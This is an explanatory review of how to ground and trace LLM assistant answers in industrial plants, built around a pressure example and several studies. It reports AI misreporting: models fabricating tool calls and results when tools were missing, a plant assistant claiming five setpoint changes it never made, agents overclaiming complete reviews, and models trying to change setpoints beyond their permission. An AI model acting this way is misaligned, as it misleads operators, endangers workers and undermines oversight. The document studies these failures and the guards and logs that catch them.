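# Provenance and grounding of safety-relevant answers from language-model assistants in industry

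## What counts as a grounded answer in a plant

A language-model assistant in a factory, power plant or grid control room answers staff questions in ordinary language, such as what a pump's temperature limit is, why a line tripped, or whether a vessel is safe to open. It is built on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue text plausibly. Some of its answers rest on plant data and others only on what the model learned in training, and an operator often cannot tell which from the answer itself. *Provenance* is the record of the queries, tool calls and documents behind an answer, with their inputs, results and times. An answer is *grounded* when evidence that the system obtained supports the answer's claims.

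The field is young. In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) screened 2,341 publications and kept 88 that describe industrial systems built around foundation models. Helping users was among the most common purposes. Three quarters of the systems were at the prototype or early validation stage, and only 9.1% offered deployment-oriented evidence.

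### How an assistant produces an answer

The model itself has no connection to the plant; it takes in text and produces text. To get a pressure reading, it has to write a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a pressure transmitter's tag (its identifier in the plant). Ordinary software around the model executes the request and adds the returned value to the model's input. The model may then make another call or write the reply. Everything from the operator's message to that reply is one *turn*. The software can log each call, its arguments and its returned value in a *trace*, but the operator sees only the reply unless the designers chose to display more.

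Some tools provide much stronger evidence than others. A *historian*, the database in which a plant stores its time-stamped process measurements, returns recorded sensor readings. A maintenance database returns what technicians wrote down. *Plant Memory* (2026), for example, gives an assistant thirteen tools for working with maintenance work orders, including one that returns an asset's history and another that ranks likely root causes. A simulator calculates what the process should do under assumed conditions, and *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) cites a project that coupled a language model to a commercial simulator. Document search finds passages in manuals and procedures. A number from any of these tools has a source, but a pressure taken from a simulator or a manual is not a measurement of the actual vessel.

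In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes. The model can then use and cite text that was not in its training data, but the method does not force it to use the passages.

The *Model Context Protocol*, an open standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives assistants a common way to find and call tools, so developers do not need to build a separate connector for each data source. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, each call in the July 2026 version is a self-contained message with the tool's name, its arguments and the identity of the calling program.

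*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) used the protocol to link assistants to three common industrial communication standards. Each adapter returns the same four fields: whether the request succeeded, the data, a structured error, and details such as the endpoint, the timing and the number of attempts. In all 210 test runs with deliberately provoked faults, the adapter returned a structured error. This is useful because a failed read then reaches the model as an explicit failure instead of a blank. But the tests ran fixed sequences of calls against simulated equipment. No language model chose the calls or wrote the answer, so the tests don't show whether a model would report the failure to the operator.

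### One sentence from four sources

Here is an invented example. At 02:14 an operator asks an assistant whether vessel V-101 is depressurised, because a maintenance crew wants to open it. The assistant replies: "The pressure is 0.2 bar." That sentence could have come from

- a live read of the transmitter on V-101, seconds earlier;
- the historian, which returned a reading from 20:14, six hours old;
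- a manual, which gives 0.2 bar as the typical pressure after venting;
- the model's memory, with no tool having returned any pressure at all.

The same process generates the sentence in all four cases. At each step, the model computes how probable every possible next fragment is, given the text so far, and the software picks one. If that text contains a tool result of 0.2 bar, "0.2" becomes very probable. Without a tool result, the model still assigns probabilities to numbers, and the software still picks one, producing a sentence with the same grammar and tone.

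Training also doesn't reliably teach a model to stop at that point. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer earns no points. In *PEN-STACK* (2026), a study of genome-writing plans, models without tools still filled in 97% to 100% of the values that only a tool could supply.

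Models sound only slightly less sure when they guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, against 40.2% of unhedged ones, so a hedge is a reason to check. The absence of a hedge is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, since 75.3% of the wrong answers had none. As a way of separating right answers from wrong ones, hedging scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same study looked at questions that did not specify what they referred to, as may well happen when someone on a night shift asks about "the vessel". The models stated which referent they had assumed, or noted that context was missing, in only 27 of 471 attempted answers.

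### What the record must contain

If the sentence cannot reveal its origin, something outside the sentence has to. For the vessel, a usable record would look roughly like this:

| Origin of "0.2 bar" | What the record would contain | What the operator may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Live read | A call to the transmitter's tag on V-101; value, unit and good status; confirmation within seconds of the reply | The transmitter reads 0.2 bar now |
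| Six-hour-old reading | A historian query for the same tag; value, unit and status; a measurement time of 20:14 | The transmitter read 0.2 bar at 20:14 |
| Manual's typical value | A document search; the manual's title, revision and page; the passage itself; no tag and no measurement time | The manual's writers regard 0.2 bar as typical |
| Model's memory | No call in the turn that returned a pressure | Nothing about V-101 |

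A number from the model's memory can be identified only by the absence of a logged source. It can't be traced to the training data, because a model's parameters do not link back to the texts that shaped them (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing the Data Trail*). The absence proves something only if the log is complete, and the model can't be relied on to keep that log because it can produce a *fabricated tool call*, text that imitates a call or gives a result that no tool returned. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), two experts confirmed ten responses that described a computation as complete when none had run. The surrounding software can record which calls happened because it executes them.

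A single timestamp is not enough to show whether a reading is current. OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging plant data, attaches a status code and two times to each value. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, the source timestamp should give the time of the last change in the value or its status, while the server timestamp gives the time at which the server received the value or the value was known to be accurate. In the specification's example, a device checks its value every half second and last sent a change three minutes ago, so the source time is correctly three minutes old while the server time is recent. A source time of 20:14 therefore does not by itself make a reading stale, because the pressure in V-101 may have stayed at 0.2 bar for six hours while the server kept confirming it. Recording only the source time could make a current value look old, while recording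 only the time of the assistant's query would hide the age of an old one. A request at 02:14 can also return a cached copy fetched earlier, because the current Model Context Protocol lets a server state how long a client may reuse a resource it has already read.

The OPC Foundation requires client software to check at least the severity of a value's status code (good, uncertain or bad) before using the value. But a server that does not support status information must return "good", so the code sometimes means only that nobody assessed the reading. A pressure reading also needs a unit that specifies its reference point, because engineers quote pressure relative to either the atmosphere or a vacuum. A reading of 0.2 bar is a slight overpressure on the first scale and a strong vacuum on the second.

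Finally, the record has to tie the sentence to a particular call. Suppose the assistant read the pressure of V-102 and searched the manual for V-101 in the same turn. The trace would hold two sources for "0.2 bar", and an operator who had only a list of calls would have to guess which one the sentence came from.

### Supported, correct and faithful

People use "grounded", "accurate" and "faithful" almost interchangeably, and the vessel shows why that is a mistake.

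A claim is *supported* when the evidence backs it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a workable test. A source *P* supports a statement *s*, understood as of a time *t*, if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". The time matters for V-101. At 02:14, "According to the transmitter, the pressure is 0.2 bar" passes. "According to a reading from 20:14, the pressure is 0.2 bar" fails, although "the pressure was 0.2 bar at 20:14" would pass. The manual supports only a sentence about what is typical. Of the four origins, then, only the live read makes the assistant's sentence a grounded answer as it stands. If the number came from the old reading or the manual, the assistant can reword the sentence to match what that source supports. If it came from the model's memory, there is no source to match, and the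 sentence is an *unsupported claim* even if the number happens to be right.

Giving a model the right document does not guarantee a supported answer either. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 35 models and found that extracting facts from documents and declining to invent missing ones are distinct abilities. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored above 90% on extraction but made up answers to nearly half of the questions about things the documents did not contain. Such a model could accurately extract facts from the manual for V-101 and still invent an answer about a vessel the manual never mentions.

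A claim is *correct* when it matches the plant. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude correctness and source quality from their test. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which compared ways of giving models a long-term memory, one system's answers were fully grounded 82.3% of the time but both correct and fully grounded only 73.6% of the time. Some of that difference may be harmless omission, since an answer can be true to its source and leave out part of what the user asked for. In a plant, an inaccurate instrument is the more worrying cause.

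*Thermal Decomposition Incident* (US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, 2002) describes a case of this kind, though it involved no language model. On 13 March 2001, at a plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, three workers began opening a waste tank that they did not know was under pressure. They had removed 22 of the 44 bolts when the cover blew off and killed them. A pressure gauge and a transmitter were on the tank's vent piping, and staff may have relied on them beforehand. But plastic had hardened in the vent line, so the gauge reading would probably have been unreliable. An assistant that reported a live reading from such a gauge, with a perfect record of its source, would have given a grounded answer that was wrong.

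A claim is *faithful* when it reports what the tool returned without altering it. An answer of 0.2 bar is unfaithful if the tool returned 2.0, or if it returned 0.2 with an "uncertain" status that the answer omits. A faithful claim can still be unsupported. If the model queries the wrong tag and receives the pressure of V-102 instead of V-101, it can repeat that number exactly, but the number is not evidence about V-101.

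*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a stricter sense. A citation is faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and influenced the model in producing it. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" from memory, then cites a retrieved page that happens to agree. The citation is correct, and the output is identical to that of a model that used the page. In the paper's experiments, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness in this sense. In a plant, if the model wrote 0.2 bar from memory and the transmitter happened to agree, the match gives little assurance about the next reading, when the transmitter may show a different value and the model may repeat its guess. Comparing the reply with the trace can catch an altered number, but it cannot show that the model used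 the right one.

### Answers that matter for safety without control

An answer is *safety-relevant* if someone may act on it in a way that affects people, equipment or the process. This includes answers from assistants that cannot open a valve or change a setpoint, as many cannot. According to *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, language models currently work best in control rooms as a backup assistant. Safety engineering already covers systems that inform operators. For example, the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) counts among dangerous failures those of alarm and monitoring systems that leave operators without information they can quickly understand and act on.

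Safety-relevant answers include statements about the state of equipment someone is about to touch, such as its pressure, voltage or temperature. They also include operating limits, diagnoses, and claims that someone has tested a relief valve or that no alarm is active. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, warn that naming the wrong cause can mislead the response to an incident. Staff also pass answers on in logs and at shift handover, and *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* (2026) points out that invented output can compromise decisions that people and machines make jointly. Reassuring answers probably deserve the most suspicion, because they remove a reason to check the equipment.

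In Augusta, workers were reassured partly by experience, because the tank had held no pressure when it was opened on earlier occasions. Relying on that experience is like relying on a typical value from a manual. CSB's *BP Amoco Thermal Decomposition Incident* recommends a stop-work rule: when workers cannot verify that equipment is depressurised, more senior managers must review and approve the opening. An unsupported answer of "0.2 bar" would undermine this rule because workers could mistake it for the missing verification. Even a supported, correct and faithful answer of 0.2 bar does not authorise them to unbolt anything. If the figure is an overpressure, it exerts a force of about 23 kilonewtons, the weight of more than two tonnes, on a cover as wide as the 48-inch opening in Augusta.

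## A metal-printing assistant tested with its tools removed

The most dangerous source of "0.2 bar" in the V-101 example was the model's memory, rather than a tool. In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) measured how often a language model answers from memory when its tools are removed. They first tested their assistant, which helps engineers choose settings for a metal 3D printer, with its tools connected. They then put the same questions to the same model with an empty tool list.

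### What the assistant does

Laser powder bed fusion builds a metal part by melting thin layers of powder with a laser. The engineer sets the laser's power and scan speed. Too much energy makes the pool of molten metal deep and narrow, which can leave pores ("keyhole"), while too little keeps the pool from reaching the layer below ("lack of fusion"). A pool that is too long for its width can break up into beads ("balling"). The laser also throws out droplets ("spatter") that land on the powder and cause defects in later layers. Such defects shorten a part's fatigue life. Manufacturers use the process for aerospace and medical parts, so a wrong setting can affect the safety of the part in use.

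AgentAM's tools are formulas fitted to 279 computer simulations of single melt tracks in one stainless steel. They calculate the spatter volume, melt pool size and a defect class from a power and a speed. The language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, reads the engineer's question, calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol and writes the answer. For 300 W and 1200 mm/s, for example, the tool returns a melt pool 92 µm deep, which is less than the 137 µm thickness of the powder layer, so the class is lack of fusion. In cross-validation, the formulas gave the same class as the simulations for 93.4% of the tracks, but nobody has yet compared the classes with printed metal.

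The server that runs the formulas has its own safeguards, which work only while it is connected. It moves any power outside 160–430 W, or speed outside 100–1500 mm/s, to the nearest limit and flags the change. If the engineer names another alloy, or a formula fails to load, the server returns an explicit error.

### Accurate numbers, looser sentences

The test had 145 prompts, ranging from terse requests such as "speed 800 power 250" to questions about alloys that the formulas do not cover. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani ran each prompt five times in a fresh conversation, for a total of 725 runs. They scored the answers against direct calls to the same tools, so an error in the formulas did not count against the language model.

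With tools, the model reported their outputs faithfully in every case scored. In all 385 answers that included a spatter value from a tool, the value matched the tool's output to within 1%. The defect class also matched in all 344 runs that reported one. The model passed the intended power and speed to the tool in 320 of the 325 runs that tested whether it had understood the settings.

These scores cover only numbers and classes, not the advice the model gave with them, which was sometimes wrong. In one transcript, the model called a melt depth of 142 µm adequate, although it was only 5 µm above the lack-of-fusion threshold. In another, it recommended 160 W as leaving room for process drift, although 160 W is the bottom of the range the formulas cover.

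The worst example is probably the prompt "is 0.5 J/mm safe?", where 0.5 J/mm is the laser energy per millimetre of track. The model failed this prompt in all five runs, mostly by answering without defining "safe". In one run it answered that every combination of power and speed at that energy was good, based on a scan it had filtered to return only good points. But 400 W at 800 mm/s also gives 0.5 J/mm, and the tool classifies that setting as balling. The tool results were all accurate, so a check of the numbers would not have caught the unsupported claim.

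### The same model with no tools

For the main comparison, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani kept the model and its system prompt (the standing instructions before every conversation) but removed all its tools. The prompt included the line "Use the provided tools for every quantitative answer; never estimate model outputs yourself."

None of the 725 runs contained a statement that the model had no access to the tools. In 80.4% of runs, the model wrote out a fabricated tool call as text. The reply ended there in 62.9% of all runs, and in the other 17.5% the model also wrote a result for the call and presented it as genuine. One such answer gave a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a 90% confidence interval, although no tool in AgentAM returns one. Another 8.3% of runs had no fabricated call but contained false claims about the formulas, such as a trained power range of 100–350 W.

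An engineer who receives raw markup instead of an answer knows that something has broken, but an invented result with a confidence interval gives no such warning. The 80.4% is therefore a good measure of how often the assistant broke, while 17.5%, about one run in six, is closer to how often it would have given an engineer a fabricated result that looked real.

The system prompt probably encouraged the imitation, since it required tool use when there were no tools. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani therefore repeated the test with two other prompts. One gave only the assistant's role. The other also told the assistant to say when no predictive model or tool was available, and not to invent outputs from one. The table covers only the 505 runs per prompt that involved a request for a prediction or recommended settings, so its share of fabricated calls is higher than 80.4%.

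| Content of the answer, without tools | Deployed prompt | Role only | Told to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated tool call | 92.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Prediction, verdict or recommended settings, no disclosure | 3.6% | 90.4% | 15.6% |
| Disclosure, then estimates | 0% | 0% | 69.5% |
| Disclosure only | 0% | 0% | 10.1% |
| None of these | 4.2% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

With the role-only prompt, the fabricated calls disappeared, but the result was arguably worse because the model answered nine requests in ten in ordinary prose, with nothing to suggest a fault. Most of these answers contained some hedge about the numbers, but none included a warning to the engineer that the numbers did not come from a predictive model.

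The instruction to disclose greatly increased disclosure but did much less to stop the assistant from giving numbers. About 80% of answers stated that no model was available, but roughly seven in eight of those went on to give estimates. These answers are partly defensible, because they honestly label the estimates as estimates and warn an engineer who reads the whole reply. The risk is that someone later copies the power and speed into a job sheet without the warning. The 15.6% of answers with no disclosure are harder to defend, because the prompt had specified exactly what the assistant should say.

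An automatic classifier produced these percentages. It agreed with a manual reading on 38 of 40 answers, so differences of a few points mean little.

### The answer guard, rule by rule

Since an instruction to the model evidently could not be relied on, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani also tested an *answer guard*, a fixed rule outside the model that blocks an answer matching a listed pattern. It sits in the chat client, between the model and the engineer, and it acts only in turns where the model has received nothing usable from any tool. An error message from a tool leaves the guard switched on. They tried five rules in different combinations:

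- (a) blocks text that imitates a tool call or a tool result;
- (b) blocks a spatter volume in cubic micrometres, or a melt pool depth, width or length in micrometres;
- (c) blocks claims of model output, such as "the model predicts", and any stated trained range;
- (d) blocks any value for spatter, the melt pool, density, porosity or roughness, unless the answer states that no model is available;
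- (e) blocks any recommended pair of power and speed, with the same exception.

The first version of the guard used rules (a) and (b). It blocked 620 of the 755 answers from the 725 runs under the deployed prompt. There were more answers than runs because some conversations had two questions. Rule (a) caught all 612 answers that contained fabricated markup, and rule (b) alone caught the other eight. Most of the predictions that got through had no units to match, like the "spatter index".

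In the runs with tools, the model legitimately answered 29 times without calling one, for example to explain a concept. The first version of the guard blocked none of these answers. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the 29 answers were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. Adding rule (c) raised the number of blocked answers from 620 to 662, but it also blocked two of the 29.

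The first version did badly under the other two prompts, where the model wrote no markup for rule (a) to detect. It blocked 12% of all answers under the role-only prompt and 11% under the prompt that asked for disclosure. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani then added rules (d) and (e). The expanded guard caught 62% of the role-only answers that made a prediction or recommendation without disclosure, up from 14%. That figure may overstate how well the guard works, because they wrote the new rules after running these baselines and tested them on the same answers.

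Under the prompt that asked for disclosure, the expanded guard caught only 11% of the answers that gave no disclosure. Most of these answers contained no number, just a verdict on the engineer's proposed setting. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani rejected a rule against such verdicts because it would have blocked 17 of the 29 legitimate answers. This is a serious gap for plants, where the riskiest answer may well be a verdict such as "Yes, V-101 is depressurised", which has no value or unit for a pattern to match.

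The exception in rules (d) and (e) is meant to pass an answer that discloses the missing model and then estimates a spatter value. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much one trusts engineers to keep the warning with the number. The question doesn't arise in designs where software outside the language model writes the numbers into the answer.

### A training range that no tool returned

The guard also switches off for the whole turn once any tool returns something usable. An invented fact can then pass alongside real ones, as happened in the runs *with* tools.

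Ten of the prompts included settings outside the range of the formulas, such as a power of 500 W. In all 50 runs of these prompts, the server moved the setting to the nearest limit, and the model's answer correctly gave the value used. In eight of the runs, the answer also gave a false trained range, such as "160–240 W" or "100–2000 mm/s". An engineer who believed the second range would think the formulas covered 1800 mm/s, when they stop at 1500 mm/s.

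This happened because the tool the model had called returned the adjusted value and a flag, but not the range. The output gave the model one limit, and the model generated the other. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani changed the tool to return the full range, then reran the ten prompts five times each. All 50 answers now stated the range correctly, and the median response time stayed at 5.8 seconds.

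The researchers concluded that a tool should return the facts users are likely to ask about, so that the model never has to fill them in. This is perhaps the study's most useful result for people who build plant assistants, because the change takes little work and doesn't depend on catching a bad answer afterwards. A pressure tool that returns only "0.2" leaves the model to supply the unit, the reference pressure and the time of measurement. If the tool returns all of these with the vessel's tag, the model has much less to make up.

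The remedy requires someone to foresee which facts the model is likely to add. Reviewers may also miss these facts when they appear in an answer. Two other instances of Claude rated the answers against a written rubric and gave failing grades to only six of the eight runs with an invented range, while a text search for stated ranges found all eight. Plants could run similar searches on their own logs for limits and times that appear in an answer but not in any tool result.

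### What this says about a silent connection failure

Suppose the server behind a plant assistant fails to start and nobody notices. The assistant still opens, accepts questions and replies. How realistic is this scenario?

Public bug reports suggest that testing the assistant without its tools is fairly realistic. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 407 reports about servers that use the protocol. In 19 of them, tools existed in the server's code but did not reach the client in usable form. Another 45 concerned the connection between the server and the application that hosts the model. Tools can also be missing because of timing, without any bug. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming assistant, describes servers that keep connecting in the background after the startup wait has ended, so a user's first question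 could arrive before the tools do.

AgentAM's main baseline closely matches this kind of outage, since it used the real system prompt and an empty tool list. The results suggest that the model itself would give no warning. The first version of the guard would replace most of the fabricated answers with a message that model values are unavailable, but how well it worked would depend on the wording of the system prompt, which developers often change.

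The client software can also run a simpler check before the model answers, to see which tools are available. Anthropic's sample code for developers, for instance, lists every server whose status at the start of a session is not "connected". A plant's client could block questions about equipment while a required tool is missing. This would have stopped every fabricated answer in AgentAM's no-tools runs, under all three prompts, without anyone having to interpret the model's prose. The guard would still be useful when the tools are available but the model does not call them.

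Neither measure helps much when a connected tool fails but reports success. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, found such cases among 833 confirmed faults, and 67% of the 55 developers they surveyed had met some fault in how servers return tool results. The AgentAM study provides little evidence about this danger because AgentAM's server returns explicit errors by design. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found that general-purpose agents gave misleading answers in up to 45% of cases when a tool failed without signalling it, and in almost none when the tool signalled the failure. Even a signalled failure may not reach the model. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Errors* page, the model can read tool errors but does not receive protocol errors, so the client has to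 tell the operator about those.

AgentAM tested only Claude Opus 4.5, and its results may not carry over to other models. Other models also mishandle missing tools, but in different ways. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a small model called xLAM-2-8b had no access to a function for placing stock orders but called it anyway, with correct arguments. The same pattern appeared in 92.3% of 78 audited failures. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, lacked the function for refuelling a car, so it silently skipped that step and started the engine. A guard that looks for imitation markup would have missed this second failure. It seems sensible to repeat the no-tools test whenever a plant changes its model or system prompt, especially as AgentAM's results varied so much with the prompt alone.

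The test was also artificial because all the tools were removed before the first question. A real connection can drop halfway through a conversation, after the tools have returned several results. Those results might make the loss more obvious to the model, or give it a better template for inventing the next one. The guard would still apply because it checks only the current turn, but for the same reason it would block an honest answer that repeated a melt depth from the previous turn.

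## An air-handling plant where the assistant reported changes it had not made

AgentAM could only advise, and it fabricated tool calls when its tools were missing. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave language models working tools and let them change settings on a real plant. The models usually reached the target, but their accounts of how were often unreliable.

Tests on live equipment are rare in this field. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Only four had reached pilot level, and none reported sustained operation.

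### The plant and the two tasks

The plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Battery factories need rooms with such air, and drying it takes roughly 43% of the energy used in battery cell manufacturing, according to Joo, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins*.

A wheel of moisture-absorbing material dries the air to a frost point (the temperature at which frost would start to form) near −40 °C. About two thirds of this air goes to the chamber through an air-handling unit, which can cool, heat or humidify it. The rest is heated to about 130 °C, dries out the wheel and leaves as exhaust. An industrial controller runs the equipment to keep quantities such as the supply-air temperature at their target values, called *setpoints*. The equipment is commercial, and several research groups use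 the plant daily.

In the dew-point task, the model had to make the air slightly less dry, raising the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. It could change only the air handler's humidity setpoint, within a range of 3% to 7%.

In the temperature task, the assistant had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success. It could change only the supply-air temperature setpoint. The chamber warms by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each 1 °C rise in supply-air temperature, with a time constant of about three hours, so its temperature may change little for a long time even after a correct adjustment.

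A program called the runner gave the model its goal and prompted it every ten minutes to continue. The runner did not specify which setpoint the model could change, or by how much, so the model had to infer this from refusals. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai with 753 billion parameters according to NVIDIA (2026), did both the dew-point and temperature tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI, did only the dew-point task. There were eight dew-point runs and six temperature runs.

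### One path for every command

The models could change a setpoint only by sending a command through a safety layer, which was ordinary software and identical in every run. The layer first checked that the setpoint could be changed in that run and that the value was within the permitted range. It then checked whether a person had recently written to the plant, and whether the change was within the plant's limits on step size, hourly change, total change and waiting time. If the command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back from the controller and logged the command. It also logged every refusal.

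The layer received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The runner had not told the models which setpoint to use, so some wrong guesses were inevitable. But 11 of the 15 were for the chilled-water setpoint, and the plant's knowledge base includes advice to adjust it together with the supply-air setpoint. A model that has good information about the plant may therefore try to change more settings than its operator intended.

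During the runs, setpoints changed only through this layer, so its log was a complete record of what the models had done to the plant. The log did not depend on anything the models wrote.

### Good control, unreliable reports

In 12 of the 14 runs, the controlled variable reached its target band, judged by a 30-minute moving average. All eight dew-point runs entered the band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command and stayed there until the end. Four of the six temperature runs reached the band in about an hour. The other two started with an unusually warm chamber after daytime experiments, and Joo and Kim do not think these two runs show whether the band could be reached.

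The reports were much worse. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, compared the factual claims in each turn with the evidence of that turn, meaning the runner's message and whatever the tools had returned. They then calculated the share of claims in each run that lacked support:

| Model and setting | Claims without support, range across runs |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, all runs | 24–68% |
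| GLM-5.2, dew-point task with query tools, standard runner | 47–59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, dew-point task with query tools | 4–19% |

(The query tools let the model look up background knowledge about the plant.)

These percentages cover claims that lack support in their own turn, and such claims may still be true. For example, a model might read a dew point of −22.5 °C at 02:00 and repeat it as current at 02:10 without a new reading. This strictness seems appropriate for a plant, for the same reason that the age of the V-101 pressure reading mattered.

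Many of GLM-5.2's unsupported claims were about the plant and came in turns where it had called no tool. GPT-5.6 Sol read data from the plant in every turn, which probably explains much of its better score. The last two rows of the table give the fairest comparison because both models had the same task and tools.

GPT-5.6 Sol does not always report its work honestly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files they had opened. GPT-5.6 Sol left files unread in 59 of 100 runs, and in 34 of those it explicitly claimed a complete review. GLM-5.3, a later version of the other model in the plant study, made the same claim in 31 of its 60 incomplete runs. OpenAI also describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed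 and verified, although it knew this was untrue.

### Five changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 plant runs, the assistant reported setpoint changes it had not made. *Agent-Diff* (2026) calls this an "action hallucination", a claim to have performed an action that does not appear in the trace. At most two of these runs can have missed the target, so at least two that reached it contained false reports. An operator who judged the assistant by the dew point or temperature alone would not have noticed that these reports were false.

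The worst case was a temperature run in which GLM-5.2 sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five setpoint changes, four of them with read-back values. A read-back is supposed to confirm that the controller accepted a change, so an operator would reasonably have taken these values as proof. Twice the model detected that the setpoint had not moved, and it attributed the difference to the plant both times.

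Reporting a change that was not made is more dangerous than doing nothing. An operator who believed the replies would think someone had already dealt with the temperature, and might look for a fault in a controller that was working properly. The false reports could also mislead the next shift if someone copied them into the plant's journal.

AgentAM's answer guard would probably not have caught this failure, because it had no rule for claims that the assistant had changed something. Comparing the assistant's reports with the safety layer's log would have caught it easily, since the assistant reported five changes and the log showed no commands.

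Coding assistants also misreport their work, though usually less blatantly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 reports. It also examined 339 claims that assistants had retracted after users challenged them. Assistants had misreported whether or when an action happened, or what it changed, in only 13 of these claims, and had overstated what real work achieved in 69%. Users may challenge some kinds of claim more readily than others, which could skew these proportions.

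### How far to trust the scores

The two judges agreed closely on which runs were worse, with a correlation of 0.98 between their shares. They agreed less on individual turns, where their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.69, just below the 0.7 threshold that Joo and Kim had registered. Joo and Kim also settled the scoring rule while the runs were under way, so the results could have influenced it.

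GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own replies as well as GLM-5.2's. The second judge gives some reassurance, but two judges' scores can correlate highly even if both judges are too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, asked a smaller model whether coding-session logs supported 99 claims. It accepted 67% of them, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. Joo and Kim checked their judges against a human on a few replayed tasks, but report no such check for the live runs. If their judges were similarly lenient, the true shares of unsupported claims would be higher than reported.

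The false setpoint reports are firmer evidence than the percentages, because the log can settle whether a command was sent.

### A partial remedy

Joo and Kim changed the runner for two of GLM-5.2's dew-point runs with query tools. The changed runner included the plant's current readings in every prompt and asked again for a tool call if the model answered without making one. The share of unsupported claims was 31% to 38% in these runs, against 47% to 59% in comparable runs without the change.

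This looks like a worthwhile improvement, but it is hard to say how much of it the new runner caused. The two runs were also shorter, so the model had fewer turns in which to depart from the evidence. Joo and Kim made both changes together, so the result does not show which one helped. Some of the drop may be automatic, because readings added to the prompt can support claims the model would have made anyway.

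About a third of the claims still lacked support. Fresh readings cannot fully prevent false reports of actions, either, because in the three-hour run GLM-5.2 saw the unchanged setpoint twice and explained it away. Telling the model to be honest may not work much better. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on tasks with broken tools or missing files and found that prompt instructions only slightly reduced how often the models concealed failures.

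### Knowledge as text or as traceable queries

An assistant also needs background knowledge about the plant, such as which sensors are unreliable and which machines stop by themselves. Joo and Kim stored this knowledge in an "ontology tower", a structured map of 162 linked entries. They supplied it to the model in two main ways: as a text of about 45,000 characters in the prompt, and through three tools for looking up an entry, following its links and listing the assumptions behind it.

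They compared these on nine tasks replayed from the plant's records, using four open-weight models. The scores below are roughly the share of expected points that each model got right:

| Model | Point names and units only | With text in the prompt | With query tools | Trials in which it used the query tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 23 of 27 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 24 of 27 |
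| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 2 of 27 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 27 of 27 |

The text helped every model. The smallest model with the text scored higher than the largest model without it, which matters for plants that keep their data on site and can run only a small model. The tools helped only the models that called them and used the results. EXAONE-4.5-33B rarely called them, while Qwen3.5-9B usually did but returned no answer in 13 of 27 trials.

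The disadvantage of the text is that it leaves no record of what the assistant used. If an assistant states that a drying unit stopped because of its own automatic logic, nobody can tell which passage the statement came from, or whether it came from the text at all. With the query tools, the trace lists each entry the model read. In one trial, GLM-5.2's fifth call returned the description of the automatic logic that explained two unscheduled stops, and an operator could open the same entry to check the diagnosis.

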